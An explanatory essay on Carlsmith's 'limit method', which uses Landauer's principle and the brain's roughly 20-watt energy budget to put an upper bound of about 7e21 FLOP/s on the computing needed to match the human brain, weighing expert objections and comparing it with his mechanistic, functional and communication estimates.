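# The limit method: bounding the brain's computing power from its energy use

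## What does the limit method calculate, and where does its number come from?

The limit method uses physics to estimate the most computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. A computer must give off a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases, so a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most about 7e21 (7 × 10^21) bits per second. If a machine needs no more than one arithmetic operation for each bit the brain erases, it needs at most about 7e21 operations per second.

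The limit method is one of four approaches that Carlsmith (2020) used in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Joseph Carlsmith was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He was trained in philosophy and consulted more than thirty experts, mostly in neuroscience, physics and computing. Open Philanthropy funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and it wanted a better idea of when AI systems might match people at various tasks. Earlier forecasters, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had tried to predict when available hardware would equal the brain. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra wanted a brain estimate because the computing power needed to run a system bears on the much larger amount needed to train it, and she was trying to work out when training would become feasible.

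Carlsmith measures computing power in FLOP/s, floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. A V100, a graphics chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. Computers also need memory and a way to move data, and Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough of both.

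He wants a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. A typical task would be to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Only inputs and outputs count, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious. He is not asking what speed the brain "runs at", a question he thinks is too unclear to answer as it stands. He is also not looking for the smallest number that would be enough. He compares himself to someone who wants to build a bridge and has one old bridge to look at. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a cleverer design might use fewer.

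His mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method starts from an artificial system that can do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The communication method estimates computing capacity from how much information the brain moves, and how far. The limit method uses the brain's energy budget and gives only an upper bound.

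Some physical limits are too high to usefully bound the brain's computing power. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to pass from one distinguishable state to another (ħ is the reduced Planck constant), so it can perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations per second. For the entire energy of a kilogram of matter, about 9e16 joules, this gives 5e50 operations per second. The figure for a brain, which weighs about one and a half kilograms, would be much the same. But a computer at this limit would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd likens its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The limit does not exclude even the highest estimate in Carlsmith's survey of the literature, which is 1e43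 FLOP/s for a simulation that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

### Landauer's principle

A much tighter limit comes from the energy a computer uses as it works. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information transfers at least kT ln 2 of energy to the surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

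The derivation starts from the difference between logical and physical states. A logical state is whatever matters for the calculation, such as a 0 or a 1 in a memory cell. A huge number of arrangements of the cell's atoms count as the same 0, so a logical state is a set of physical states. Sagawa (2013), in *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*, illustrates this with a very simple memory, a box with a wall down the middle and a single gas particle inside. The bit is 0 if the particle is anywhere in the left half and 1 if it is anywhere in the right half.

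Entropy measures uncertainty about the state of a system. If the particle is equally likely to be in either half, the uncertainty over logical states is one bit, or k ln 2 in thermodynamic units. The memory's total entropy is this plus the uncertainty about where the particle lies within its half. Erasing the bit puts the particle in the left half regardless of where it started, which reduces the logical uncertainty from one bit to zero. The particle still has the same amount of room within its half, so the uncertainty about its position there is unchanged, and the memory's total entropy falls by k ln 2.

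By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. The energy this takes depends on the temperature. Adding energy to almost any system gives its parts more possible arrangements, which raises its entropy, and temperature is the energy needed per unit of entropy gained. Raising entropy by k ln 2 at temperature T therefore takes kT ln 2 of energy. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel calls temperature the exchange rate between energy and entropy, and regards Landauer's principle as little more than a restatement of the definition of temperature. Riedel adds that other parts of the computer can temporarily absorb some entropy, but only a finite amount. A brain that keeps computing must eventually release it into its surroundings.

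We can also get the same figure from the mechanics of the box. Suppose we pull out the wall, then slowly slide a piston in from the right until the particle has only the left half to move in. A one-particle gas in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so the work needed to halve the volume is kT ln 2. The particle has the same energy at the end as at the start, so all of that work must leave as heat.

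Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for operations that erase no information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is one of these, because its input can always be worked out from its output. Such operations are called logically reversible.

The principle requires only that the kT ln 2 pass to the surroundings as heat. Many accounts call this energy "dissipated", which is not quite right, because dissipation strictly means creating new entropy. In the slow compression, the memory loses k ln 2 of entropy and the surroundings gain exactly k ln 2, so the total does not change. Sagawa shows that the process can even run backwards: the particle pushes the piston out again, heat flows in, and the work is recovered. The original bit is still lost, because putting back the wall traps the particle in a random half. Erasure is therefore logically irreversible but can be thermodynamically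 reversible if it is slow enough. A real device dissipates whatever energy it loses beyond the kT ln 2.

Physicists have tested the principle directly since 2012, when a group in Lyon built a laboratory version of the box from a microscopic bead in a trap with two wells. In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), a later account of the work, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto report that the average heat levels off at kT ln 2 as the erasure gets slower. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) extended the test to magnets that might be used in practical devices. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, reviews several more experiments in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019). In one of them, moving charge across a resistor without erasing information dissipated much less than kT ln 2, as the theory predicts.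 *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) found that clouds of ultracold atoms obey a generalised form of the principle, although the experiment did not involve erasing a bit.

There is some dissent. The Open Philanthropy report mentions a 2016 experiment by López-Suárez and colleagues, who claimed to have performed a logically irreversible operation using arbitrarily little energy. But they said explicitly that their result does not apply to cases where entropy actually falls, which are the cases the limit method relies on.

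### The sum at 20 watts

Body temperature is 37 °C, or 310 kelvin, and the brain is within about a degree of it. Cold air outside makes no difference, because, as Open Philanthropy's notes from Riedel explain, the brain has to push its entropy out through the skull and the blood. The calculation is then short:

- Energy per bit: 1.38e-23 J/K × 310 K × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules.
- Erasures per second: 20 J/s ÷ 3e-21 J ≈ 7e21.

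Power is the only one of these inputs in much doubt. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found are between 10 and 20 watts. An estimate of about 12 watts comes from measurements of the brain's oxygen uptake, and one of 20 watts comes from the rule of thumb that the brain uses a fifth of the body's roughly 100 watts. Some of the brain's energy also goes on upkeep, such as making proteins and lipids, rather than directly on signalling. The Open Philanthropy report cites rough estimates that upkeep takes 25% of the energy used by cortical grey matter and 40% of the energy used by the brain as a whole. The calculation gives the following results with these alternative values.

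| Energy counted | Watts | Bit-erasures per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 W, all of it | 20 | 6.7e21 |
| 20 W less 25% upkeep | 15 | 5.1e21 |
| 20 W less 40% upkeep | 12 | 4.0e21 |
| 12 W, all of it | 12 | 4.0e21 |
| 12 W less 25% upkeep | 9 | 3.0e21 |
| 12 W less 40% upkeep | 7.2 | 2.4e21 |

The upkeep share could be larger still. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) estimates that only about half of the brain's energy relates directly to information processing. Half of 12 watts would allow 2e21 erasures per second. None of this changes the answer by as much as a factor of four, and it makes sense to use the high figure for a ceiling, as Carlsmith does.

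A larger discrepancy comes from an earlier version of the same calculation. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, also divided 20 watts by the Landauer limit at body temperature, but he took the limit to be 1.3e-21 joules and got 1.6e22 operations per second. Carlsmith noticed the difference of about a factor of two and could not explain it. Sandberg's energy per bit is too low. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, give the limit at room temperature as about 2.9e-21 joules, and it must be slightly higher at body temperature because it rises with temperature. The most likely cause of the error is that Sandberg multiplied kT by the base-10 logarithm of 2, which gives 1.3e-21 joules, instead of the natural logarithm, which gives 3e-21. Dividing 20 watts by 3e-21 joules gives the correct figure of about 7e21 operations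 per second.

Sandberg's paper still gives a sense of how high this limit is. He divides the operations among 100 billion neurons with about 8,000 synapses each. With the corrected figure, the limit would allow each synapse to erase more than 8 million bits per second. He also borrows an estimate, from a simple mathematical model of neurons, that the brain actually loses about one bit each time a neuron fires, or 1e11 bits per second across the brain. That is nearly eleven orders of magnitude below the limit, though the estimate depends entirely on the model.

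Carlsmith found only one other attempt of this kind. In it, de Castro (2013) put the limit on the brain's fast, automatic inferences at 1e23 operations per second. At one erasure per operation, that rate would take about 300 watts, so the figure cannot come from the same inputs.

Whether one can simply divide the brain's power by kT ln 2 is a harder question than which numbers to use. David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, raised it in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). Landauer's formula covers a special case, with two equally likely states and a single heat bath (surroundings that absorb the heat). The brain is an open system in a steady state, constantly taking in new inputs and performing many computations at once. Its entropy changes little from moment to moment, but Landauer's principle concerns the drop in entropy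 at each step of a calculation. The brain also has correlations between distant bits and more than one heat bath. Wolpert thought that a rigorous version of the method would need a large research project.

Wolpert did offer a simplified picture in which the calculation holds. The brain does one computation after another, with each new input restoring the uncertainty and each computation using energy to reduce it. On that basis he judged the calculation legitimate as a first pass. He said it could not get into a physics journal but might get into a popular science one, and that anyone who believes replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 1e22 FLOP/s would need to address it. His worry was about rigour, and he did not suggest that a careful treatment would give a much higher number. Riedel had fewer reservations and was very convinced that the brain erases no more than about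 1e22 bits per second.

### From erased bits to ordinary arithmetic

For a conventional digital computer, it is easy to convert erased bits to FLOP/s. An operation takes in two n-bit numbers and outputs one. Someone who sees only the answer 81 can't tell that the inputs were 58 and 23, so unless the machine keeps one of the inputs, it has erased at least n bits. An ideal computer running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7e21 bits per second, so it could perform at most 7e21 ÷ 8, or about 9e20, 8-bit FLOP/s. With 4-bit numbers, the limit is about 2e21.

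Real circuits also erase bits on the way to the answer. The Open Philanthropy report cites a 2011 comparison of digital multipliers by Hänninen and colleagues, in which the most efficient design erases 8n² bits per n-bit multiplication. An 8-bit multiplication then erases 512 bits, which lowers the ceiling to about 1e19 multiplications per second. Present-day chips erase more, roughly one bit each time a transistor switches. A digital 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors, and if each switched once per multiplication, the ceiling would be nearer 2e18.

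Carlsmith gives little weight to the figures for digital multipliers, because an analog circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with only four to eight transistors. All of these conversions are also for a machine that does standard arithmetic, which the brain may not do. He keeps his main figure at 7e21 FLOP/s, which allows one operation for every bit the brain could erase.

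## Does a limit on erased bits limit the FLOP/s required?

Physics alone does not turn a limit on erased bits into a limit on FLOP/s. Landauer's principle limits the brain to about 7e21 erasures per second, but a calculation can take many arithmetic steps and erase almost nothing. One example, which Carlsmith credits to the philosopher of physics David Wallace, is factoring a semiprime, a product of two primes such as 15 (3 × 5). Multiplying the factors recovers the original number, so factoring is logically reversible, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for the task. Yet an ordinary computer needs a huge number of FLOPs to factor a large semiprime.

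Carlsmith uses his bridge analogy again to show how a limit on erased bits can fail to limit the FLOP/s required. FLOPs are the bricks and erased bits are the mortar. Suppose that every brick needs a pound of mortar, and that the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is made of bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to match it. If it is made of steel, we can't conclude this, because a little steel might do the work of many bricks with hardly any mortar. Nobody knows whether the brain is like the brick bridge or like the steel one, in which case it could do the work of many FLOPs while erasing few bits.

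### Computing without erasing

An adder erases nothing if it keeps one of its inputs, turning (x, y) into (x, x + y). If the output is (58, 81), we can subtract to find that y was 23. Landauer noticed in 1961 that a machine can do any operation without erasing information, by setting aside what it no longer needs, as Michael Frank explains in *Back to the Future* (2018).

The trouble is that the leftovers pile up. A machine with finite memory must eventually clear them out, and if it does so by erasing them, it pays the energy it had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way round this:

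1. Run the calculation forwards in reversible steps, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This is reversible, since blank memory holds nothing to lose.
3. Run the steps backwards, which turns each intermediate result back into blank memory.

The machine ends up with only the input and the answer. Rewinding takes less energy than erasing because it uses information the machine still has. Landauer's minimum applies to a process that resets a memory in the same way whatever the memory holds. If the process depends on the memory's actual state, the minimum can be zero, according to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021). Bennett's method can use such a process because the machine keeps the input, which determines each intermediate result.

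Rewinding roughly doubles the running time. It can also take far more memory, because the machine must store a record of every step. A program that goes through a million entries with a 20-bit counter might need only a few dozen bits of working memory, but its reversible version would accumulate at least a million leftovers. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) describes this increase in memory as exponential, though later methods reduced it by using more time. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Riedel says that a version Bennett published in 1989 makes a calculation at worst two or three times slower. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* also concludes that a reversible calculation need not take much more time or memory than the original.

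Wolpert thinks none of this saves energy in a machine that has to work more than once. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he argues that the machine must return to its initial state before it can start again. To do that, it has to erase the old input and everything it stored along the way, which cancels the saving. Riedel replies that inputs and outputs must be erased, but that for most interesting calculations they are tiny compared with the intermediate results.

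Riedel seems to be right about long calculations, because Bennett's method clears the intermediate results without erasing them. Only the input and the answer remain, and their size doesn't depend on the number of steps between them. Erasing them could take very little energy. As a rough guide, Carlsmith cites an estimate that a retina takes in 36 gigabits per second, and erasing all of that at body temperature would take about a ten-billionth of a watt, out of the brain's 20 watts. Wolpert's objection has more force if the brain does many short calculations. For example, a neuron that treated each batch of incoming signals as a new problem would have to erase each batch. Wolpert's *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) is also more measured than his remarks to Carlsmith. It finds that reversible circuits have some thermodynamic advantages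 and some disadvantages, and that counting the erasures they avoid is not enough to work out the advantages.

If Wolpert is right, reversible computers are less promising, but the limit method is more useful. The brain would have no easy way to do a lot of computing with few erasures, so a limit on its erasures would come much closer to a limit on its computing.

### Does a useful operation erase a bit?

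Since reversible computing is possible in principle, the limit method needs some claims about the brain itself. Carlsmith sets out these premises, where an "operation" is the smallest step that does something useful for the brain's task performance:

- **(1)** An operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
- **(1\*)** An operation in the brain dissipates at least 0.69 kT, on average.
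- **(2)** One FLOP is enough to replace such an operation, on average.

Premise (2) combined with either (1) or (1\*) gives the bound of 7e21 FLOP/s. We need Landauer's principle to relate the erasures in (1) to energy use, while (1\*) is already about energy.

The arguments for premise (1) are about algorithms. Riedel points out that the software people write is full of irreversible steps, apart from some reversible stretches such as Fourier transforms. He also thinks perception requires a lot of erasure. When a rock flies at your head, trillions of photons carry information about it to your eyes, and your brain has to reduce this to a decision to dodge left or right. Neurons seem to erase information too, because a neuron's voltage resets each time it fires. If that voltage holds anything relevant to the task, the reset destroys it.

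These arguments make it likely that the brain erases many bits, but premise (1) requires at least one erased bit per operation. The rock example shows only that much more information goes in than comes out, and there could be any number of reversible steps in between. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, expects computing systems to erase about one bit per operation, because they don't generally do a long series of complicated things with one bit, erase it, and then start on the next. He accepts that a system could transform a whole image without erasing anything, but thinks this would raise the FLOPs required by only a small factor. He bases this on intuition from simple operations on small amounts of information and doesn't offer a proof.

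Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, doubts that irreversible operations are the natural default. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), he argues that if biology could make useful reversible parts, brains may have relied on them from the start and never needed to convert irreversible algorithms into reversible ones. He imagines proteins that directly multiply a list of numbers by a large matrix. To avoid erasing anything, the multiplication would have to be one that another multiplication could undo, like a rotation. Christiano thinks such matrices would be as useful for deep learning as any others. For a list of 1,000 numbers, one such multiplication would replace about two million FLOPs without having to erase any bits. Kaplan did not find the example helpful, but it shows that premise (1) depends on what biology can build.

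### How much energy does an operation use?

Building reversible parts is very hard. An ordinary computer can use energy to force its components into the states that the next step needs. A reversible computer can't, so, as Christiano explains, its calculation has to work with whatever states the components are in. Avoiding erasures also helps little unless the hardware is already extremely efficient. If a device dissipates thousands of kT per operation, saving 0.69 kT makes almost no difference.

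The brain's known mechanisms are far less efficient than that. A neuron in the cortex uses about 2.4e9 molecules of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, to send one electrical pulse, or spike. Splitting one molecule releases about 25 kT, so a spike dissipates about 6e10 kT. Carlsmith gives the range as 1e10 to 1e11 kT, and Wolpert regards this as the energy used to move a single bit.

Christiano estimates that the timing of a spike carries about ten bits, but even then a spike uses 6e9 kT per bit. If the spike reaches 8,000 synapses and each performs one operation, it uses about 7.5 million kT per operation. For spikes to be an exception to premise (1\*), each would have to stand for about 9e10 useful operations.

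Kaplan gives general reasons to expect the brain to waste energy. It has to make its signals large enough to stand out from noise, and this produces heat. It also relies on diffusion, in which molecules spread out at random, and this always increases entropy. Frank, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), contrasts this with reversible devices, which can use inertia to carry signals with very little loss. He sees no evidence that biological systems do anything similar.

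Frank allows for a possible exception in the chemistry inside cells. Reactions near equilibrium, such as those that keep conditions in a cell stable, might dissipate less than a kT per operation and still do something useful for cognition. He says there is no evidence for this, but also none that rules it out. He assumes for now that any such effects would add only a little to the work of simulating the brain. Kaplan doubts that neurons do a lot of hidden computing, because neurons are fairly similar across species. The hidden machinery would presumably also exist in simple animals with very few neurons, where it is hard to see what it would be for.

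We can also start from ATP, without using Landauer's principle. One ATP molecule supplies about 25 kT, or about 1.1e-19 joules at body temperature, so 20 watts is enough for about 2e20 molecules per second. Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. On that assumption, matching the brain takes less than 2e19 FLOP/s, which is more than 300 times below the main bound.

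The brain's ATP supply is fairly well established. Carlsmith cites a separate estimate that the cortex uses 3.4e21 molecules per minute and accounts for 44% of the brain's energy, which implies about 1.3e20 molecules per second for the whole brain. The figure of ten molecules per FLOP is much less certain, because it rests on Christiano's judgement of what biology can do. Even at one molecule per FLOP, the limit would be about 2e20 FLOP/s.

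Protein synthesis is the best evidence that biology can get much closer to the Landauer limit than a spike does. Ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, read a genetic message and add the matching amino acids one at a time. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Kempes and colleagues that puts the energy used per amino acid at only about ten times the limit. Wolpert, who worked on the research, told Carlsmith that the gap was about a hundredfold. So we can't assume that everything in a cell uses millions of times the minimum energy.

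But even ribosomes don't break premise (1\*), because they still use more than the minimum energy. If the brain spent all 20 watts on operations that each used 10 to 100 times the minimum, it could perform between 7e19 and 7e20 of them per second. Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes, though he says he doesn't know. The efficiency of the brain as a whole is also in dispute, for example in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

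Computer chips are much further from the limit than ribosomes. The V100 graphics chip performs 1e14 FLOP/s on 300 watts, or 3e-12 joules per FLOP, which is about 1e9 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Carlsmith also gives a smaller gap for digital computers, 1e5 to 1e6, but this is per erased bit, and a FLOP on a real chip erases thousands of bits. Chips have improved since the V100, but even one a hundred times as efficient would use about 1e7 times the Landauer limit per FLOP.

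Reversible chips could in principle close this gap. In 2020 Frank said that the closest existing devices were fairly rudimentary, like simple oscillators, and that the transition might take decades even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems. He estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* notes some progress towards building reversible devices since Bennett's early work. Engineers' difficulties suggest that a brain full of reversible parts would be a remarkable achievement, though they don't prove that evolution also failed.

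### Is one FLOP enough?

Premise (2) looks safe if the brain's operations resemble those of a digital circuit. A FLOP is a large unit of computation, since a digital chip uses thousands of transistors for a single multiplication. If the brain's smallest useful step is more like one logic gate changing one bit, replacing that step takes far less than a FLOP. For this reason, Riedel and Frank both suggest that logic operations would be a better unit than FLOPs.

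The premise is much less plausible if we have to simulate the physics. A sealed box of gas at a steady temperature dissipates no energy, but a computer tracking every collision between its molecules would need more FLOPs the longer the simulation ran. We can infer very little from the energy a process dissipates about how many FLOPs it takes to simulate that process in detail. The estimate of 1e43 FLOP/s for a molecule-by-molecule brain simulation amounts to more than 1e21 FLOPs for each 0.69 kT the brain uses.

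So premise (2) depends on Carlsmith's decision to require only that a machine match the brain's task performance. Most of the molecular detail presumably makes no difference to whether someone can fix a piece of software, so a machine that does the same job can leave it out. Wolpert draws a similar distinction between re-implementing the brain's computation and emulating the brain. He warns that emulation could be much more demanding, because the brain's biochemistry directly performs some operations that are hard to simulate in silicon.

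This doesn't settle how much detail the task requires. Riedel accepts the step from erasures to FLOP/s if the brain does digital or analog computation that a digital computer can simulate with modest overhead. He would find it "fairly shocking" if the brain didn't, but gives that a small probability. A neuron that receives and sends few bits could also still do a lot of computation. Christiano points out that a neuron could in principle receive an encoded logical formula and report whether any combination of true and false values satisfies it. The answer is a single bit, but finding it can take a vast number of steps. He doesn't believe that neurons do anything like this, and he finds it hard to think of a function that would need a detailed neuron model rather than a simpler one.

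Stephen Larson, who co-founded a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, is much more cautious. The worm has only 302 neurons, but in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* (2020) he says that no model had yet captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system. He thinks very simple neuron models are unlikely to be enough, and that anyone who wants to leave out a biological mechanism should have to show that it doesn't matter. His project has a stricter aim than Carlsmith's, since the simulation must also match measurements taken inside the worm. Larson accepts that the worm's neurons may do little computing that matters for its behaviour. Still, his experience is a good reason not to treat premise (2) as obvious.

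### How far Carlsmith and the experts trust the bound

Riedel, Kaplan and Christiano are all confident that the brain's performance requires no more FLOP/s than the bound allows. Kaplan thinks the true number is so much lower that he compares the method to using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He still finds it a useful answer to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes. Christiano doesn't think the energy needed to erase bits can give an upper bound by itself. He is confident because he thinks it would be hard for biology to build such efficient parts.

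Frank leans weakly towards the view that a digital model of cognition could leave out any subtle reversible processes, but he is not a neuroscientist and would not bet on it. Larson is not persuaded by the method, because some of the brain's computing might not erase any bits. Wallace supplied some of the main objections, including that the number of bits erased is not a universal measure of a computation's complexity. He also thought it risky to use models of neural computation to estimate the brain's erasures, since anyone who already knows how the brain computes can count the FLOPs without the limit method.

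The three confident experts come from physics and computing, but the main doubt about premise (2) is a question for neuroscience. Carlsmith also admits that his way of finding experts may have favoured people who expect the brain to need fewer FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7e21 FLOP/s, and that 1e21 or even 1e20 would probably be more than enough. He thinks this mainly because the experts are confident in the premises, which he also finds plausible, and partly because his other methods give lower numbers. But he doesn't think that physics sets a clean upper bound. The arguments he finds most persuasive are about how much energy the brain's hardware dissipates, and they hardly use Landauer's principle. They convert energy directly to FLOP/s without counting erased bits, and he sees no special reason for them to use 0.69 kT as the energy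 per FLOP rather than, say, the 25 kT in a molecule of ATP.

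## How does the bound compare with Carlsmith's other estimates, and why is it so much higher?

Carlsmith's main figures run from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s, and the bound is the largest of them.

| Method | FLOP/s | How he gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 1e13–1e17 | Spikes arriving at synapses each second × 1–100 FLOPs, plus the cost of neurons' decisions to fire |
| Functional | 1e12–1e20 | FLOP/s to do the work of the retina or part of the visual cortex, scaled up to the whole brain |
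| Communication | 1e14 or less, up to 3e17 | The brain's data traffic compared with that of computers |
| Limit | 1e19–7e21 | 20 watts divided by the Landauer energy, with between about 500 erased bits and one per FLOP |

He puts most weight on the mechanistic method. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the inputs. The brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. A sum from the middle of the range looks like this:

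- Synapses: 1e14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 FLOPs = 1e15 FLOP/s.
- Firing decisions: 1e11 neurons × 1,000 time-steps per second × 13 FLOPs = 1.3e15 FLOP/s.

The total is 2.3e15, or 1e15 to the nearest power of ten. One FLOP per spike is enough for a simple model of how a synapse affects the next neuron, and the other nine allow for complications. The 13 FLOPs are the number needed to run Eugene Izhikevich's simple model neuron for one millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a more detailed standard model, would bring the firing decisions to about 1e17, which Carlsmith thinks is more than the brain's tasks require. Simple learning rules take only three to five FLOPs each time a synapse changes, but learning is a large uncertainty because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it.

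The functional method gives a much wider range. Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 1e9 calculations per second. He assumed that each of its million output cells detects edges or motion ten times per second, and that each detection takes 100 calculations. The brain is between a thousand and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether we compare neurons, mass, energy or synapses, so this gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion; it also anticipates motion, for example. Neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need far more computing than Moravec allowed, and scaling them up gives 1e16 to 1e20. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts from a program that classifies images and gets 1e13 to 3e17, with adjustments he describes as very made-up.

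Carlsmith hasn't checked the communication estimates in any depth. The lower one comes from Paul Christiano's rough comparison with a V100 chip, which seems to move data at least as fast as the brain does. If the chip also computes at least as well as the brain, 1e14 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. The higher one comes from AI Impacts, a research group that counts each spike through a synapse as a step through a network, then converts steps per second to FLOP/s using the ratio between them in supercomputers.

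Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s. The main bound is seven times that figure, so he should be at least as confident that the requirement is below the bound.

### What would the bound exclude?

If the bound is right, a machine can match the brain's performance without copying it in fine physical detail. Simulating the brain's electrophysiology, meaning the flow of charge through each part of each neuron, would take an estimated 1e22 FLOP/s. Including the brain's metabolism would raise this to about 1e25, and simulating the brain at the level of molecules would take 4e29 or more. These simulations could still need that much computing power even if the bound is right.

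Simulating the brain in metabolic detail would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power as the bound allows, while electrophysiological detail would take less than 1.5 times as much. Estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the limit method gives a good reason to leave out metabolism and molecules, but hardly any reason to leave out electrophysiology.

Work on one type of cortical neuron helps to show how simulating a mechanism differs from reproducing what it does. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that running a detailed model of this neuron for every neuron in the brain would take 1e24 FLOP/s. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what such a model would do. By Carlsmith's count, the network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add operations per millisecond of one neuron's activity, or about 1e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons.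 The network does much the same job as the detailed model with perhaps a thousandth of the computation.

The scaled-up network still needs 1e21 FLOP/s, just below the bound. Carlsmith gives this result little weight on its own, because the network predicts voltages and individual spikes very precisely and a smaller one might be good enough. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording also takes high estimates seriously. He told Carlsmith that neurons are very non-linear and that learning probably involves many factors spread across the cell. On this view, the brain might need 1e20 FLOP/s.

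The bound allows both figures, but they look doubtful given that the brain's supply is about 2e20 ATP molecules per second. At 1e21 FLOP/s, each molecule would have to power useful work equivalent to five FLOPs. Kording's figure would leave two molecules per FLOP, while Christiano would bet on ten or more. Either these models use more FLOPs than the job requires, or the brain gets much more work from each molecule than Christiano expects.

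### Are the methods independent?

Carlsmith trusts the bound partly because his other estimates are lower. Someone who accepts the bound because the mechanistic estimate is lower can't then use the bound as new evidence for that estimate.

Carlsmith also describes the arguments behind the limit method as an independent source of evidence, because many of them would still apply if the specific assumptions of the other methods were wrong. This is true of some of them. For example, if neurons did a great deal of hidden chemical computing, the mechanistic sum would be far too low, since it counts only spikes and firing decisions. But the hidden chemistry would still need energy, so the ATP supply would limit it too.

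The argument from the energy of a spike is less independent of the mechanistic method because, much like that method, it counts one operation at each synapse the spike reaches. If this count misses most of the computing, it makes the FLOP/s estimate too low and the energy per operation too high.

Christiano contributed to the limit method and also supplied one of the two communication estimates, so a mistaken intuition of his could affect both. I would therefore base the case for the bound mainly on the ATP supply and general facts about the brain's hardware, and treat the lower estimates as modest extra support.

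### Why is the gap so large?

If the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP. That is about 7 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit, or the energy from nearly 200,000 ATP molecules. The bound is about 7 million times higher than 1e15 because it assumes that the brain does the equivalent of a FLOP with only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

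The brain uses much of its energy for things other than computing. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) assign only 0.2 watts to computing in the cortex, and more than 20 times as much to sending signals over long distances. At 3e-21 joules per bit, 0.2 watts is enough to erase 7e19 bits per second.

This estimate covers only the cortex, which accounts for about 44% of the brain's energy use. If the rest of the brain spends the same share on computing, the total is about 0.45 watts, and the bound falls to 1.5e20 FLOP/s. On these figures, the factor of 7 million is roughly the product of two ratios. The brain uses about 44 times as much energy in total as it spends on computing, and its computing uses about 150,000 times the Landauer minimum per FLOP.

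Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computing uses 1e8 times as much energy as the best possible device would. Their figure is higher because they count bits of information, a little over 7 per neuron per second, while the mechanistic method counts thousands of FLOPs per neuron per second. Their budget of 0.2 watts also depends on how they define computing, and it is too low if axons do useful processing as well as carrying signals. It's safer to keep all 20 watts for an upper bound and use the audit to explain why the true number is probably much lower.

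### Could the brain do the same work with much less energy?

The factor of 150,000 could reflect wasted energy, or it could reflect the energy that cells need to compute reliably. Writers on the forum LessWrong argued about this at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, claimed in 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell replied that it is already close to the limit for any practical computer of its kind.

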